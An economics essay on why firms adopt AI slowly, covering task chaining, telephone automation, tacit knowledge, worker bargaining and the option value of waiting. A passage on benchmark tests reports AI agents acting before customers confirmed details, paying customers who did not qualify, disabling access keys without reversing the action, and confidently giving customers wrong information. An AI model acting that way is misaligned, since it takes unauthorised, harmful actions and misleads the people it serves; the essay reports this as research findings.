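The formula behind the theory implies that official figures understate productivity growth as long as investment grows faster than the stock of capital. Carollo and colleagues describe a surge in data-centre investment that will probably continue. If hidden investment is following the same path, the official figures should still be too low and should not yet have begun to overstate growth. Strong growth in 2025 or 2026 would then have to come from real gains from AI large enough to outweigh the understatement, or from something other than AI, such as software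 that firms bought in the 2010s.

The J-curve method estimates hidden investment from the recorded investment that accompanies it, which is a weakness for AI because hidden investment may not follow data centres. It takes place mostly at firms that use AI, such as an insurer retraining its claims staff. These firms mainly rent AI, and a subscription is usually recorded as an ordinary expense, not as investment. For much of the economy, the method therefore has no recorded investment to estimate from, so anyone can assume whatever amount of hidden investment makes the theory fit.

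Following individual firms would provide a better test. Researchers could compare firms that had reorganized around AI by 2025 with similar firms that had not. If the first group were no more productive by 2030, that would count against the theory, provided the researchers had chosen the date in advance. Otherwise, supporters could always say that the gains need more time. The comparison would also have to include firms that failed, because counting only the survivors would make AI look better than it was.

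The J-curve theory predicts that the gains from AI depend on reorganization, so large gains at firms that changed only their software would also count against it. If an insurer could buy an AI system, leave its procedures and staff as they were, and immediately settle twice as many claims, the need to reorganize would not be delaying growth.

In the best-known public test of his optimism, Brynjolfsson has a $400 bet with Robert Gordon, the economist who doubted the computer revival, on how fast American productivity will grow this decade, Marketplace reported. The result will show whose forecast was better, but not whether AI or reorganization explains the growth rate.

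## Why automating one task does little until the workflow is redesigned

In the earlier example of a claims office with ten one-hour steps, fully automating one step saves 10 per cent of the work. In practice it saves less, because somebody has to give the AI the file and check the result. If that takes 12 minutes, the saving falls to 8 per cent.

The saving also depends on where the automated steps are. Suppose AI can do five of the ten. If they alternate with human steps, employees spend five hours on their own steps and one hour on five checks, so a claim takes six hours. If the five steps are consecutive, the AI can do them in a row and an employee checks only the final result, so the claim takes 5.2 hours. An office can automate scattered steps without changing anyone's job, but grouping them may require reordering the process and moving work between people.

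### One check for several steps

The proportions in that example come from *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), which models how a firm divides a sequence of work between people and AI. The smallest unit of work in the model is a "step", which most economic models call a task. A task in this model is one or more neighbouring steps that a worker handles as a unit, and a job is the set of neighbouring tasks that one worker does. An "AI chain" is a series of steps that AI does in a row, with a person checking only the last. Allianz's Project Nemo resembles one, since several agents work on a claim before a person decides on the payment.

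A chain succeeds only if the AI gets every step right. Otherwise the worker has to run it again, so the expected time is:

time for a chain = time to instruct the AI and check the result once / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

Each *q* is the chance that the AI gets one step right. For five steps that take five hours by hand, with 12 minutes for each attempt, the formula gives these times:

| AI's chance of success at each step | Checking after every step | One check at the end |
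|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 80% | 75 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 95% | 63 minutes | 16 minutes |

When AI is unreliable, having it do five steps in a row without a check after each is slower than working by hand. As its reliability rises from 80 to 95 per cent, an office that checks every step saves only another 12 minutes, while an office that lets the AI run all five steps cuts its time by more than half. Better AI may therefore do little for a firm until the firm changes how it uses the AI. Demirer and colleagues offer this to explain the productivity J-curve. It explains why gains start slowly, but not why productivity would fall, because their model includes no cost of switching from one arrangement to another.

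Chaining can also make it worthwhile to automate a step that a person does faster than AI. Suppose an employee needs ten minutes to look up a customer's past claims, while AI with a 90 per cent success rate needs about 13, including the check. If AI also does the steps before and after, equally reliably, the three steps take 37 minutes when the employee does the lookup, because that breaks the chain, and 16 minutes when AI does all three.

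These savings assume, generously, that the final check catches every mistake and takes no longer for a long chain than for a short one. An employee who sees only a proposed payout may not notice that the AI read the wrong policy several steps earlier. To find out, the employee would have to open the file, and if each hidden step added 12 minutes to the check, the savings would disappear.

### Hand-offs between jobs

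Work also takes longer when it passes from one person to another, who has to read the file and ask about whatever is missing. Firms accept these hand-off costs because specialists are cheaper than people who can do everything. In the model, a worker's wage reflects all the skills that the job requires, even during its simplest parts:

cost of a job = total skill required × (hours of work + hours of hand-off)

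Demirer and colleagues give an example with three tasks. The first requires a skill level of 3 and takes one hour, the second requires a level of 1 and takes two hours, and the third requires a level of 2 and takes two hours. Handing over the work takes three hours after the first task and half an hour after the second.

| Who does the work | Cost without hand-offs | Cost with hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
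| Three specialists | 9 | 18.5 |
| One person does tasks 1 and 2, another does task 3 | 16 | 18 |
| One person does task 1, another does tasks 2 and 3 | 15 | 24 |
| One person does everything | 30 | 30 |

Hand-offs double the cost of the cheapest arrangement and change which arrangement is cheapest. Paying a more versatile worker then becomes worthwhile because it avoids the slow hand-off after the first task.

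In the short run, firms in the model keep jobs, skills and wages as they are and use AI only within each job. If the five automatable steps in the claims office are split between two employees, the office needs two chains with two checks, and one employee must still hand the file to the other. In the long run, the firm can redraw the jobs so that one person oversees all five steps. "Long run" means only that jobs can change, and the model does not estimate how many years that takes.

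AI might also make hand-offs easier, for example by summarizing a file for the next person. Demirer and colleagues leave this out and count only the hand-off effort that depends on personal contact and unwritten know-how. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models the time managers spend coordinating their staff. In the model, AI can reduce the routine part but not the time needed for consequential decisions. If each employee takes up 10 per cent of a manager's time, the manager can supervise ten people. If AI removes all the routine work but decisions still take 2 per cent per employee, the limit rises to 50, and AI cannot raise it further. Farach assumes that this minimum decision time exists, and nobody has measured it.

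### Do people use AI in chains?

Demirer and colleagues tested their model on about 18,000 tasks in 872 American occupations. Records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude showed which tasks people were using AI for, and earlier research had rated which tasks AI could speed up. A language model put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order. All three of their predictions held:

- Tasks that people do with AI tend to be next to each other, more often than when the researchers shuffled the order at random.
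- Among occupations with the same share of tasks suited to AI, people use AI for substantially fewer tasks where the suitable ones are scattered.
- People are more likely to use AI for a given kind of task in occupations where they also use it for the neighbouring tasks.

The second result is the most useful for forecasting, because it suggests that counting the tasks AI can do overstates how much work people will give it. But the evidence is indirect. A language model guessed the order of the tasks, and when the researchers varied its instructions, two versions of the order typically agreed on about 80 per cent of task pairs. Neighbouring tasks also tend to be similar, so people might use AI for both even if chaining saved no time. The data cover individual conversations and do not show whether any employer redesigned jobs, so they support the short-run part of the model much better than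 the long-run part.

### Ninety years to replace telephone operators

In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a switch that could connect telephone calls without an operator. The Bell System, the network of telephone companies owned by AT&T, began its first dial service in 1919. Dial covered 32 per cent of the system by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, and the last manual exchange switched over in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used company archives, newspapers and census records to find out why the change took so long.

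Connecting a call was a simple task, but much of the business depended on having a person do it. Operators also timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who did not know a number. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, which a numeric dial did not allow until AT&T printed letters beside the digits. Before a city could switch to dialing, the local company had to rewire its exchange or build a new one, and give customers new telephones, numbers and directories. It also had to teach customers to dial, and it needed mechanics as well as temporary operators for jobs that were about to disappear. A regulator had to approve any change in prices.

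Census records show that in cities of up to 100,000 people, switching to dial cut the number of operators by nearly half, while the number of clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers grew. AT&T's engineers had predicted that the number of operators needed would fall by 70 to 80 per cent, but people still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

Much of the 90-year delay had other causes. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s found that automatic switches neither saved much money nor improved the service. The switches did not match operators' speed and accuracy until around 1917, so the adoption lag in the largest cities began only then, nearly thirty years after Strowger's invention. It began later still in small towns, where there was less money to save. A network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, which made manual switching much more expensive in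 large cities. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7 per cent of those outside the top 500.

Reorganization therefore probably explains part of the delay before 1919 but little of the sixty years after it. Feigenbaum and Gross cannot tell how many years reorganization added, because AT&T was improving the switches and adapting the business at the same time. American regulation is unlikely to be the main cause of the delay, since Britain and Australia also took more than sixty years to go from their first automatic exchange to their last manual one. Lack of competition could be the main cause, because state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries.

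### When one change makes things worse

In 1990 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued that a firm's practices often complement each other, meaning that each is worth more when the others are in place. So changing one practice alone can lower performance, even if changing all of them would raise it.

Feigenbaum and Gross build this into a model in which one central task, such as connecting calls, is part of every activity in the firm. Each activity also has a task of its own, such as billing. Automating either task saves money, but so does using the same technology for both:

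cost of an activity = 1 − (*α*/2 × number of automated tasks) − (*β* if both tasks use the same technology)

Suppose *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.2. An activity that would otherwise cost $100 has two tasks, assessing a claim and paying it. If people do both tasks, it costs $80. If AI assesses the claims but the payments team still works from paper files, someone has to copy out the AI's results, and the cost rises to $85. If both tasks are automated, the cost falls to $50.

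The order of changes matters when many activities share a central task. An insurer might have ten activities, costing $800 in total, that each combine claims assessment with a separate task. If it automates the separate tasks one at a time and leaves assessment until last, its costs rise by $5 with each change, reaching $850, and then drop to $500. If it automates assessment first, costs jump to $850 but fall by $35 with each later change, and are below the original level after two. These figures exclude the price of the technology.

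An insurer on the first path would see ten projects in a row raise its costs, and a sensible manager would probably stop after two or three. Pilot projects, which firms use to avoid expensive mistakes, could therefore lead them to reject a change that would pay off once completed. Complete redesign avoids the bad intermediate stages, but it is slow to plan, several departments have to agree to it, and a mistake can disrupt all of them at once. North Carolina's cotton mills partly fit this pattern, since those that combined electricity with steam or water power gained almost nothing.

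In the model, partial automation loses money only if *β* is greater than *α*/2, meaning that mixing technologies costs more than automating one task saves. With a *β* of 0.1, the cost of an activity would fall from $90 to $85 and then to $60, so the insurer could automate one task at a time. Firms can also make mixing cheaper. AT&T developed semi-mechanical switchboards that linked manual and automatic exchanges, and an AI system that can fill in a payments team's existing forms serves the same purpose.

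### More hypotheses than experiments

In scientific research, AI speeds up some steps much more than others. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, nearly half of whom used AI every day. Those who reported a net time saving estimated it at just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). They spent most of that time on more research.

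The extra research often has to wait for a later step. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and that 41 per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time with AI, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output.

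How much work checking takes depends on the field. In an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu said that researchers in computational fields can complete the whole cycle from hypothesis to test on a computer. A biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it to find out whether it works. In the chain model, this laboratory experiment is the final check, and it takes just as long however quickly AI did the earlier steps.

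The extra hypotheses may still be useful even if the backlog grows, because a laboratory that can run ten experiments a year may learn more by choosing them from 200 ideas than from 20. However, the study did not assess the quality of the hypotheses. The scientists also came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users, and they described their own work from memory.

### Tasks that firms can automate separately

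Many technologies have spread quickly because they required few other changes. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid seed corn, which farmers could plant without changing much else, and antibiotics, which doctors could prescribe without reorganizing medicine. They also cite the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who distinguish AI that fits into an existing process from AI that needs a new one. Detecting fraud in financial transactions is an example of the first kind, because a bank can replace one scoring method with another without changing the surrounding work.

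This is a good reason to expect some gains from AI straight away. It may also explain why Allianz could build Nemo so quickly, since small claims for spoiled food need little from the rest of the company. But the gain from automating a separate task is limited by its share of the work, as in the office that saved one hour in ten. The early gains may therefore be small unless separate tasks make up most of what a firm does.

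More capable AI could also avoid the problem by taking over a whole process at once. Demirer and colleagues expect little benefit from automating parts of a tutor's work, because preparation alternates with conversation, but they think AI might eventually take over the entire sequence. In the claims office, AI that was 95 per cent reliable at all ten steps would cut the employee time needed per claim from ten hours to about 20 minutes, including repeated attempts, and would eliminate hand-offs between steps. The insurer would still have to connect the new process to its payment systems, regulator and customers, much as AT&T had to teach the public to dial.

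## Knowledge that firms have never written down

An insurer that wants AI to take over a whole process must first explain how the process works, and often nobody has written that down. Procedures cover the usual case, and staff handle the rest from memory, habit and conversations with colleagues. A better model does not automatically include this knowledge, so collecting it could prolong the adoption lag even while AI improves quickly.

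### What AI needs to approve an invoice

Home insurers pay plumbers and builders to carry out repairs. Suppose a plumber bills $1,240 for a job that the insurer had approved at $1,100, and the written procedure says to reject any invoice more than 10 per cent above the approved price. An experienced clerk pays it anyway. The pipe burst on a Sunday, and a manager agreed by phone last year that this plumber could charge extra at weekends. To reach the same decision, AI would need five things, any of which could be missing:

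| What the AI needs | For this invoice | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the systems | The invoice, the approved price and the claim file | Approved prices are in an old database that other software cannot read |
| A record of past cases | Earlier invoices and the clerk's decisions | The record says "approved" but gives no reason |
| Unwritten rules and exceptions | The agreement about weekends | Only the manager and the clerk know about it |
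| Permission to act | Authority to release the payment | Company policy requires an employee's approval |
| Feedback on results | Whether the payment was right | Plumbers complain when they get too little, not when they get too much |

Access is mostly an engineering problem, and AI makes it easier because it can read scanned paper and use some programs designed for people. The unwritten reasons for past decisions are harder to supply. AI that learned only from the decisions themselves might conclude that the insurer tolerates overcharging by 13 per cent, or that it never questions this plumber. The mistake would then be hard to notice, because few people would complain about an AI that approved too much.

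*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) argues that written procedures generally state what to do but rarely when it stops working. A procedure may tell staff to empathize with an upset customer before discussing a solution. It probably leaves out the customer who grew angrier with each expression of sympathy and only wanted to know the refund amount. According to *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026), the engineers who build AI agents typically have no direct access to such knowledge, so their agents work in ideal cases and break down in real ones. These explanations are plausible, but they do not establish how common such failures are.

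### Skills people cannot describe and facts nobody has asked about

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down and often cannot fully state. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". In 2014 the economist David Autor used this idea to explain which work computers had taken over. A conventional program follows rules that a programmer has written. It can do bookkeeping because people can state the rules, but it cannot write a persuasive letter because good writers cannot say exactly how they do it. Autor called this limit Polanyi's paradox.

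Machine learning weakens the limit, since a model can find patterns in examples without anyone stating a rule. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) treats this as the main difference between AI and earlier automation. The best evidence comes from a company that gave more than 5,000 customer-support workers an AI assistant trained on the conversations of its most successful staff. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) reports that productivity rose by 15 per cent on average, and rose most among novices and less skilled workers. This pattern would be expected if the assistant passed on the best workers' habits.

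The support company was an easy case, however, because it already had recordings of past conversations and knew which workers did well. Staff also stayed in charge of each conversation and could supply knowledge the assistant lacked.

A model learns general skills, such as reading an invoice or writing a polite refusal, from millions of public examples before any insurer uses it. But the weekend agreement appears in no training data, and even a highly intelligent model could not deduce that this plumber may charge extra on Sundays. It could at most flag the clerk's decisions as odd and request an explanation.

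But the clerk could answer that question in one sentence. Much of what only a firm's staff know is therefore not tacit in Polanyi's stricter sense, because they could easily state it but have never needed to. Each of these facts should be easier to collect than a skill like judging whether a builder is honest, although a large insurer may have thousands of such facts.

### Hayek's argument about local knowledge

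In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek used a similar observation to argue against central planning. An economy depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry is about to travel half empty or which shop has surplus stock. Hayek thought no planner could gather this knowledge in time to use it, so the people who have it should make the decisions.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) applies the argument to firms. Its model has a head office and two local managers, each with a physical asset, such as a café, that is worthless without the manager's knowledge of local tastes. If the managers cannot pass that knowledge on, the firm produces more when they control the cafés. Control gives them more reason to learn about their customers, because they could profit from what they learn even if they fell out with head office.

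If AI can record the knowledge and send it to head office, central control becomes better whenever

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

Here *λ* is how many times more valuable a manager's investment becomes when head office runs both cafés together, and *α* is the share of that investment's value the manager could obtain without head office. If *α* is 0.2, central control is certain to be better once coordination raises the investment's value by more than 60 per cent.

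Some centralization of this kind happened before modern AI. In the 1980s a computer system at the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. Much of the knowledge these systems needed was sales figures, which tills could record automatically, whereas a promise made by phone leaves no such record.

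Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that people may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data and in work that depends on physical skill or reading faces. They expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves. They analyze how a firm would organize itself once AI could do all cognitive work, but they do not estimate how long firms would need to record what their staff know. Their analysis also implies that a manager whose discoveries go straight to head office has less reason to make new ones.

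### Which firms were ready for AI

If AI depends on accessible records, firms with modern data systems should be the first to adopt it. The Census Bureau's 2021 survey of American factories, about 23 per cent of which used AI, fits that expectation. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that AI use was associated with cloud computing and predictive analytics, which is software that forecasts events such as machine failures from past data. AI use was not associated in the same way with older on-site computers or with software that only summarizes what has happened.

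This fits the five requirements. Cloud systems make data easier to reach, and a factory that already predicts machine failures must have past cases with known outcomes. But the link does not prove that these systems made AI possible, because managers who like new technology may buy all of it. Factories that managed production in a more structured way also used more AI, while factories that had been more productive did not. McElheran and colleagues take this as a sign that a lack of organizational readiness was an important barrier.

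Managers most often named cost and the lack of a suitable use, followed by a lack of expertise. A manager may see no use for AI because there is none, or because nobody has examined the factory's processes closely enough to find one. The survey also predates the widespread use of language models, which can work with messy text that most earlier systems could not handle.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares listed American companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organizations, with those that did not. The median buyer had 2,934 employees, against 424 for the rest. Buyers had also accumulated more spending per employee on sales and administration, a rough measure of organization capital. This link was only half as strong, and no longer statistically significant, when technology companies and other research-heavy sectors were excluded.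 It is weak evidence that organization capital helps firms adopt AI, and part of the link may exist because rich companies buy more of everything.

A lack of written knowledge has not stopped people from using AI. The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise generated rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organizations that already had it in June 2025. The most common uses were writing, communication and bringing information together, and in such work an employee can type whatever background the AI needs into the request. An unattended agent that approves invoices has no employee to supply that background. Chatterji and colleagues, who work for OpenAI or are paid by it as contractors, conclude that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their processes.

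### How agents fail without context

In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on facts that no document in a company states directly. They generated a fictional financial-technology company with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls. One question was how large a discount the company owes a customer for poor service. The contract record lists zero, but at the end of one call a salesperson promised five percentage points for every month in which the customer had reported an urgent problem, up to 15. The customer had reported urgent problems in four months, so the right answer is the maximum, 15 per cent.

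The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5.1, answered correctly in 18 of 24 attempts. Four of the six models answered correctly in at most six. One of those four, Claude Sonnet 5, had correctly answered 25 of 27 other questions about the same company when the question or a document stated all the rules. The hardest questions required agents to work out which of several similar records the company relied on, such as which renewal offer a customer had signed. On two of these questions, all the agents combined gave one correct answer in 72 attempts. The strongest agents searched less on these two than on any others and never declined to answer, so they seem to have stopped once they found a plausible record.

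The test covers only one artificial company, was written by employees of the firm that built it, and has no human results for comparison. It was easier than real work in that the records contained every answer, but harder in that the agents had no colleagues to ask.

Gruenbaum and colleagues describe the missing knowledge as a handful of facts that an employee learns in the first weeks. If they are right, unwritten knowledge would delay each process by weeks rather than decades. Staff turnover is evidence for this view, since firms pass this kind of knowledge on every time they replace a clerk. But a new clerk learns from colleagues who stay, and an insurer that replaced a whole department with AI at once would lose the people who could give the AI this knowledge.

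A second test compared missing knowledge with other causes of failure. In *Context2Agent Bench*, Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) had AI systems read a simulated company's documents and chats and build customer-support agents from them. Deleting key clauses from two of the company's rules lowered the share of requests that the agents handled correctly by a median of 15 percentage points. One deleted clause named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. Without it, agents built by six of the seven AI systems failed every request of that kind. They sent the requests to a team named only in an outdated note and assured customers that it was the right team, when they should have left the team assignment unchanged or called in a person.

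Yet most failures happened even though the agent had the rule it needed. At a simulated airline with more than 10,000 documents, agents that had every relevant rule still failed four in ten requests. Many guessed when they should have asked the customer, or acted before the customer had confirmed the details. About nine in ten agents paid customers who politely asked for a payment they did not qualify for. An insurer has good reason not to let such an agent release money, however well the insurer has documented its rules.

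All these support agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the weaker models in the test by Gruenbaum and colleagues. Better models should make fewer mistakes of judgement and may be more likely to detect that a rule is missing, but they would still have to get the rule from somebody.

Firms also have to maintain written knowledge, like the rest of their intangible capital, because rules change. Agents that searched the airline's original documents did 11 to 13 points worse on rules that had changed than on new ones, because old versions were still in the files. The gap was 3 to 7 points for agents whose builders had condensed the documents into organized notes and updated those notes.

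### How AI can collect what staff know

AI can do much of the collecting itself. The evidence is good for only one of the main methods:

| Method | What it captures well | What it can miss | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording calls and screens | Habits of skilled staff, routine steps | Reasons that nobody says aloud | Higher productivity among more than 5,000 support workers |
| Reading documents and messages | Agreements that people made in writing | Spoken agreements, and which version is current | Tests in simulated companies, with many failures |
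| Interviewing staff | Facts that people can state when asked | Skills they cannot describe | Feasible in a small experiment, but no test of the results in use |
| Learning from corrections | Exceptions, as they come up | Errors that nobody notices | Mostly argument |

In the interviewing experiment in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 61 professionals worked through a realistic problem from their own field, such as a customer demanding a discount, while simulated coworkers asked them what to do and why. A language model turned their answers into a list of reusable knowledge, which participants could edit but mostly left unchanged. The study took about an hour. AI can therefore draw out knowledge that people recognize as their own, but the experiment was about willingness to share and did not show that another AI could do the job with the list.

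Teaching an AI agent by correcting it takes staff time. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) uses the term "institutional knowledge tax" for the time software engineers have to spend spelling out what they know when an agent makes mistakes. This time is an investment in organization capital if the firm saves each correction, but staff have to repeat any correction the agent forgets.

Corrections also come only after a mistake, and some mistakes do harm. In tests by Devanathan and colleagues, agents disabled customers' access keys or issued payments at the start of a conversation, then failed to reverse these actions when customers corrected a detail. An insurer could avoid such harm by having the AI make practice decisions alongside the clerk for a while, but the AI would learn rare exceptions slowly. An exception that comes up once in 2,000 invoices would take about 40 weeks to appear at an office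 that handles 50 a week, however fast the AI is.

The insurer could avoid this delay by using its records of past cases. AI could go through ten years of invoices in a day, pick out the decisions that contradict the written procedure, and ask the clerk about each one. This would work only if the insurer had kept the invoices and the clerk still worked there and was willing to explain.

### Why staff might withhold it

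The clerk may have good reason not to explain. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) models this as a two-year bargaining problem. As an invented example, suppose the clerk's work is worth $100,000 a year, and the clerk and the insurer evenly split what they gain by working together. Without AI, each gets $50,000 a year.

If the clerk shares everything in the first year, the insurer can train an AI that would produce $60,000 a year alone. Employing the clerk then adds only $40,000, so the clerk's pay falls to $20,000 in the second year, for a two-year total of $70,000. If the clerk withholds the crucial knowledge, the AI is useless and the first year's work is worth only $80,000. The insurer expects this and pays $40,000 in the first year, then $50,000 in the second. The clerk earns $90,000 in total, more than by sharing. The insurer also gets $90,000, less than the $100,000 it would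 have had if AI did not exist.

Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,039 American workers. More than 80 per cent said they had expertise, in areas such as dealing with clients, that went beyond their employer's documents and training. All of them watched a video about what AI can do at work, and half saw a version that added that employers can train AI on records of their staff's work. That half said they were more likely to refuse monitoring and withhold documentation. Among workers with useful information in private messages or AI chats, those who saw the added information were about 6 per cent less willing to share any of it. The draft is preliminary, and these are stated intentions that the workers did not have to act on.

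Song and colleagues had participants make an actual decision about sharing their knowledge. Of those asked to let AI systems reuse it, 77 per cent agreed, compared with 97 per cent of those asked to share it with human professionals. The results were broadly similar when sharing meant adding the material to a real public collection. The size of the gap is very uncertain because each group had about 30 people. Most people agreed to let AI systems reuse their knowledge, but the study involved no employer who might replace them.

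Staff cannot withhold all information from their employers. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 75 per cent of American firms said they collected data by monitoring their workers, and 90 per cent of those firms said workers could not opt out. A clerk can hardly hide which invoices they approved, but they can easily keep quiet about their reasons, which the records lack.

Paying workers for their knowledge might help. In the model, workers who own the data about their work have no reason to withhold it, but each worker who sells their data weakens the others' bargaining position. Collective ownership avoids this problem and leaves both workers and the firm better off than they would be without AI.

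There is not yet good evidence on how much AI is slowed down inside real firms by employees withholding what they know. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026), in *Creating AI Coworkers*, registered an experiment that invites about 5,000 employees of a large consulting firm to train AI agents on their own knowledge. Half of them can earn recognition, better promotion prospects and rights they keep if they leave. The trial runs until July 2027, and its main measure is how many employees sign up.

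## When it pays a firm to wait for better AI

An insurer may know how to reorganize around AI and have staff willing to help, yet still hold off because the same project will be cheaper next year. The option value of waiting is what a firm gains by postponing a costly, hard-to-reverse investment until conditions improve. A simple calculation suggests that waiting for better AI usually adds a few years of delay at most, and less when progress is very fast, even though AI progress creates the reason to wait.

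### A rule for acting now

Suppose redesigning claims handling would cost an insurer $1 million today and save it $200,000 a year from then on. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the savings are worth $2 million, so the project is profitable. But AI is getting better at writing the software and testing the new process, which cuts the cost of the redesign by 40 per cent a year.

While it waits, the insurer loses savings at a rate of $200,000 a year. It gains $100,000 a year by keeping its $1 million invested elsewhere, and a further $400,000 a year from the falling cost. It should therefore wait. If *C* is the cost, *b* the yearly benefit, *r* the discount rate and *g* the rate at which AI progress cuts the cost, acting now pays only if

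*b* ≥ (*r* + *g*) × *C*

Without progress, the insurer would need savings of only *rC*, or $100,000 a year. With progress at 40 per cent, it needs $500,000.

The case for waiting weakens as the cost falls, because 40 per cent of a smaller cost is a smaller saving. After *T* years the redesign costs *Ce*^(−*gT*), so the value today of a plan to act then is

value = *e*^(−*rT*) × (*b*/*r* − *Ce*^(−*gT*))

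This value is highest when the cost has fallen to *b*/(*r* + *g*), which gives a best delay of

*T* = ln((*r* + *g*)*C*/*b*) / *g*

If the result is zero or negative, the insurer should act at once. In the example, it should wait 2.3 years, until the redesign costs $400,000. Waiting raises the project's value from $1 million to about $1.27 million.

| Rate at which the cost falls, per year | Yearly saving needed to act now | Best delay from today | Cost when the insurer acts | Total lag since the project first became profitable |
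|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200,000 | None | $1,000,000 | 6.9 years |
| 20% | $300,000 | 2.0 years | $667,000 | 5.5 years |
| 40% | $500,000 | 2.3 years | $400,000 | 4.0 years |
| 80% | $900,000 | 1.9 years | $222,000 | 2.7 years |
| 160% | $1,700,000 | 1.3 years | $118,000 | 1.8 years |

These are continuous rates, so 160 per cent means that the cost falls by about 80 per cent over a full year.

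Faster AI progress raises the threshold a project must meet before the firm should start it, but the project also reaches that threshold sooner. As progress gets faster, the delay from today therefore rises to a peak of about 2.3 years and then shrinks.

The last column is closer to an adoption lag, which begins when a project first becomes profitable. In this example, that happened when the redesign cost $2 million. If the cost has always fallen at the same rate, the whole lag is ln(1 + *g*/*r*)/*g* years, whatever the values of *b* and *C*. The lag gets longer as progress slows, because the cost then takes years to fall even a little below the break-even point, but it can never exceed 1/*r*, or ten years at a discount rate of 10 per cent.

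### Costs that better AI does not reduce

The rule assumes that AI progress makes the whole redesign cheaper. Some parts, such as agreeing on new duties or teaching staff to work differently, may cost just as much in three years. If only a share *s* of the cost falls as AI improves, the threshold for acting now drops to (*r* + *gs*)*C*. At a rate of 40 per cent, the insurer should then wait only if more than a quarter of the cost is falling. If half of it is, the best delay is 1.3 years instead of 2.3.

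Two common arguments for slow adoption, that reorganizing is slow and that firms will wait for better AI, therefore weaken each other. If reorganizing is mostly human work that AI cannot speed up, a firm gains little by putting it off. If AI can do much of the work, a firm has more reason to wait, but the wait is short because the cost of reorganizing falls quickly.

A firm loses some of its skill when it switches technologies, and waiting may not reduce that loss. In 1996 the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Yaw Nyarko modelled a firm that gets better at a technology by using it, but can carry only part of that skill over to the next one. The bigger the technological jump, the more skill it loses. A firm that is very good at using its current technology may therefore never switch, while a less experienced rival switches and overtakes it. Hoppe's (2002) survey, *The Timing of New Technology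 Adoption*, relates the model to others in which experience with an old technology is a barrier to adopting a new one.

Waiting for much better AI could make this loss larger if the new process has even less in common with the old one, or smaller if better AI is easier to work with. The American factory data fit the general idea, since older plants lost the most productivity when they adopted AI.

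### Expecting something better

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg made the basic argument in 1976, in a paper republished as *On technological expectations* (1983). He argued that behaviour that would look irrational if technology stayed the same often makes sense given what firms expect. A manager who refuses to buy a profitable machine may expect a better one soon.

Steelmaking may be an example. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance, dates from 1949, but the first major American producer adopted it only in 1964. It accounted for 12.2 per cent of American steel capacity in 1968 and 80 per cent by 1980. According to Hoppe, the economist Ulrich Doraszelski attributes such lags to firms waiting until a new technology is sufficiently advanced. The dates alone cannot confirm this explanation, as steelmakers may also have delayed because their old furnaces still worked.

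*Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (Balcer and Lippman, 1984) models a firm that expects a series of improvements and revises its expectations as time passes. The firm buys the best available technology once its own has fallen far enough behind. If no improvement arrives for a while, the firm may buy a technology it had earlier turned down.

A pause in AI progress could speed up adoption. An insurer that expects a much better model every few months has a reason to put off redesigning its operations around AI, but it loses that reason once it believes the models have stopped improving.

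### Uncertainty about the benefit

The simple rule treats future costs and benefits as known. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain why uncertainty is a separate reason to wait. A firm cannot recover the money it spent on a redesign that disappoints, but while it waits it can still decide against the redesign.

Suppose the redesign still costs $1 million, and that cost is not falling. The redesign will save either $350,000 or $50,000 a year, with equal chances, and the insurer will find out which in a year. The average saving is $200,000, so acting now is worth $1 million on average. If the insurer waits, it goes ahead only in the good case, where the project is worth $2.5 million. That case has a 50% chance, so waiting is worth about $1.14 million after discounting by a year. Waiting is better even though the average saving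 is twice what the insurer needs to break even.

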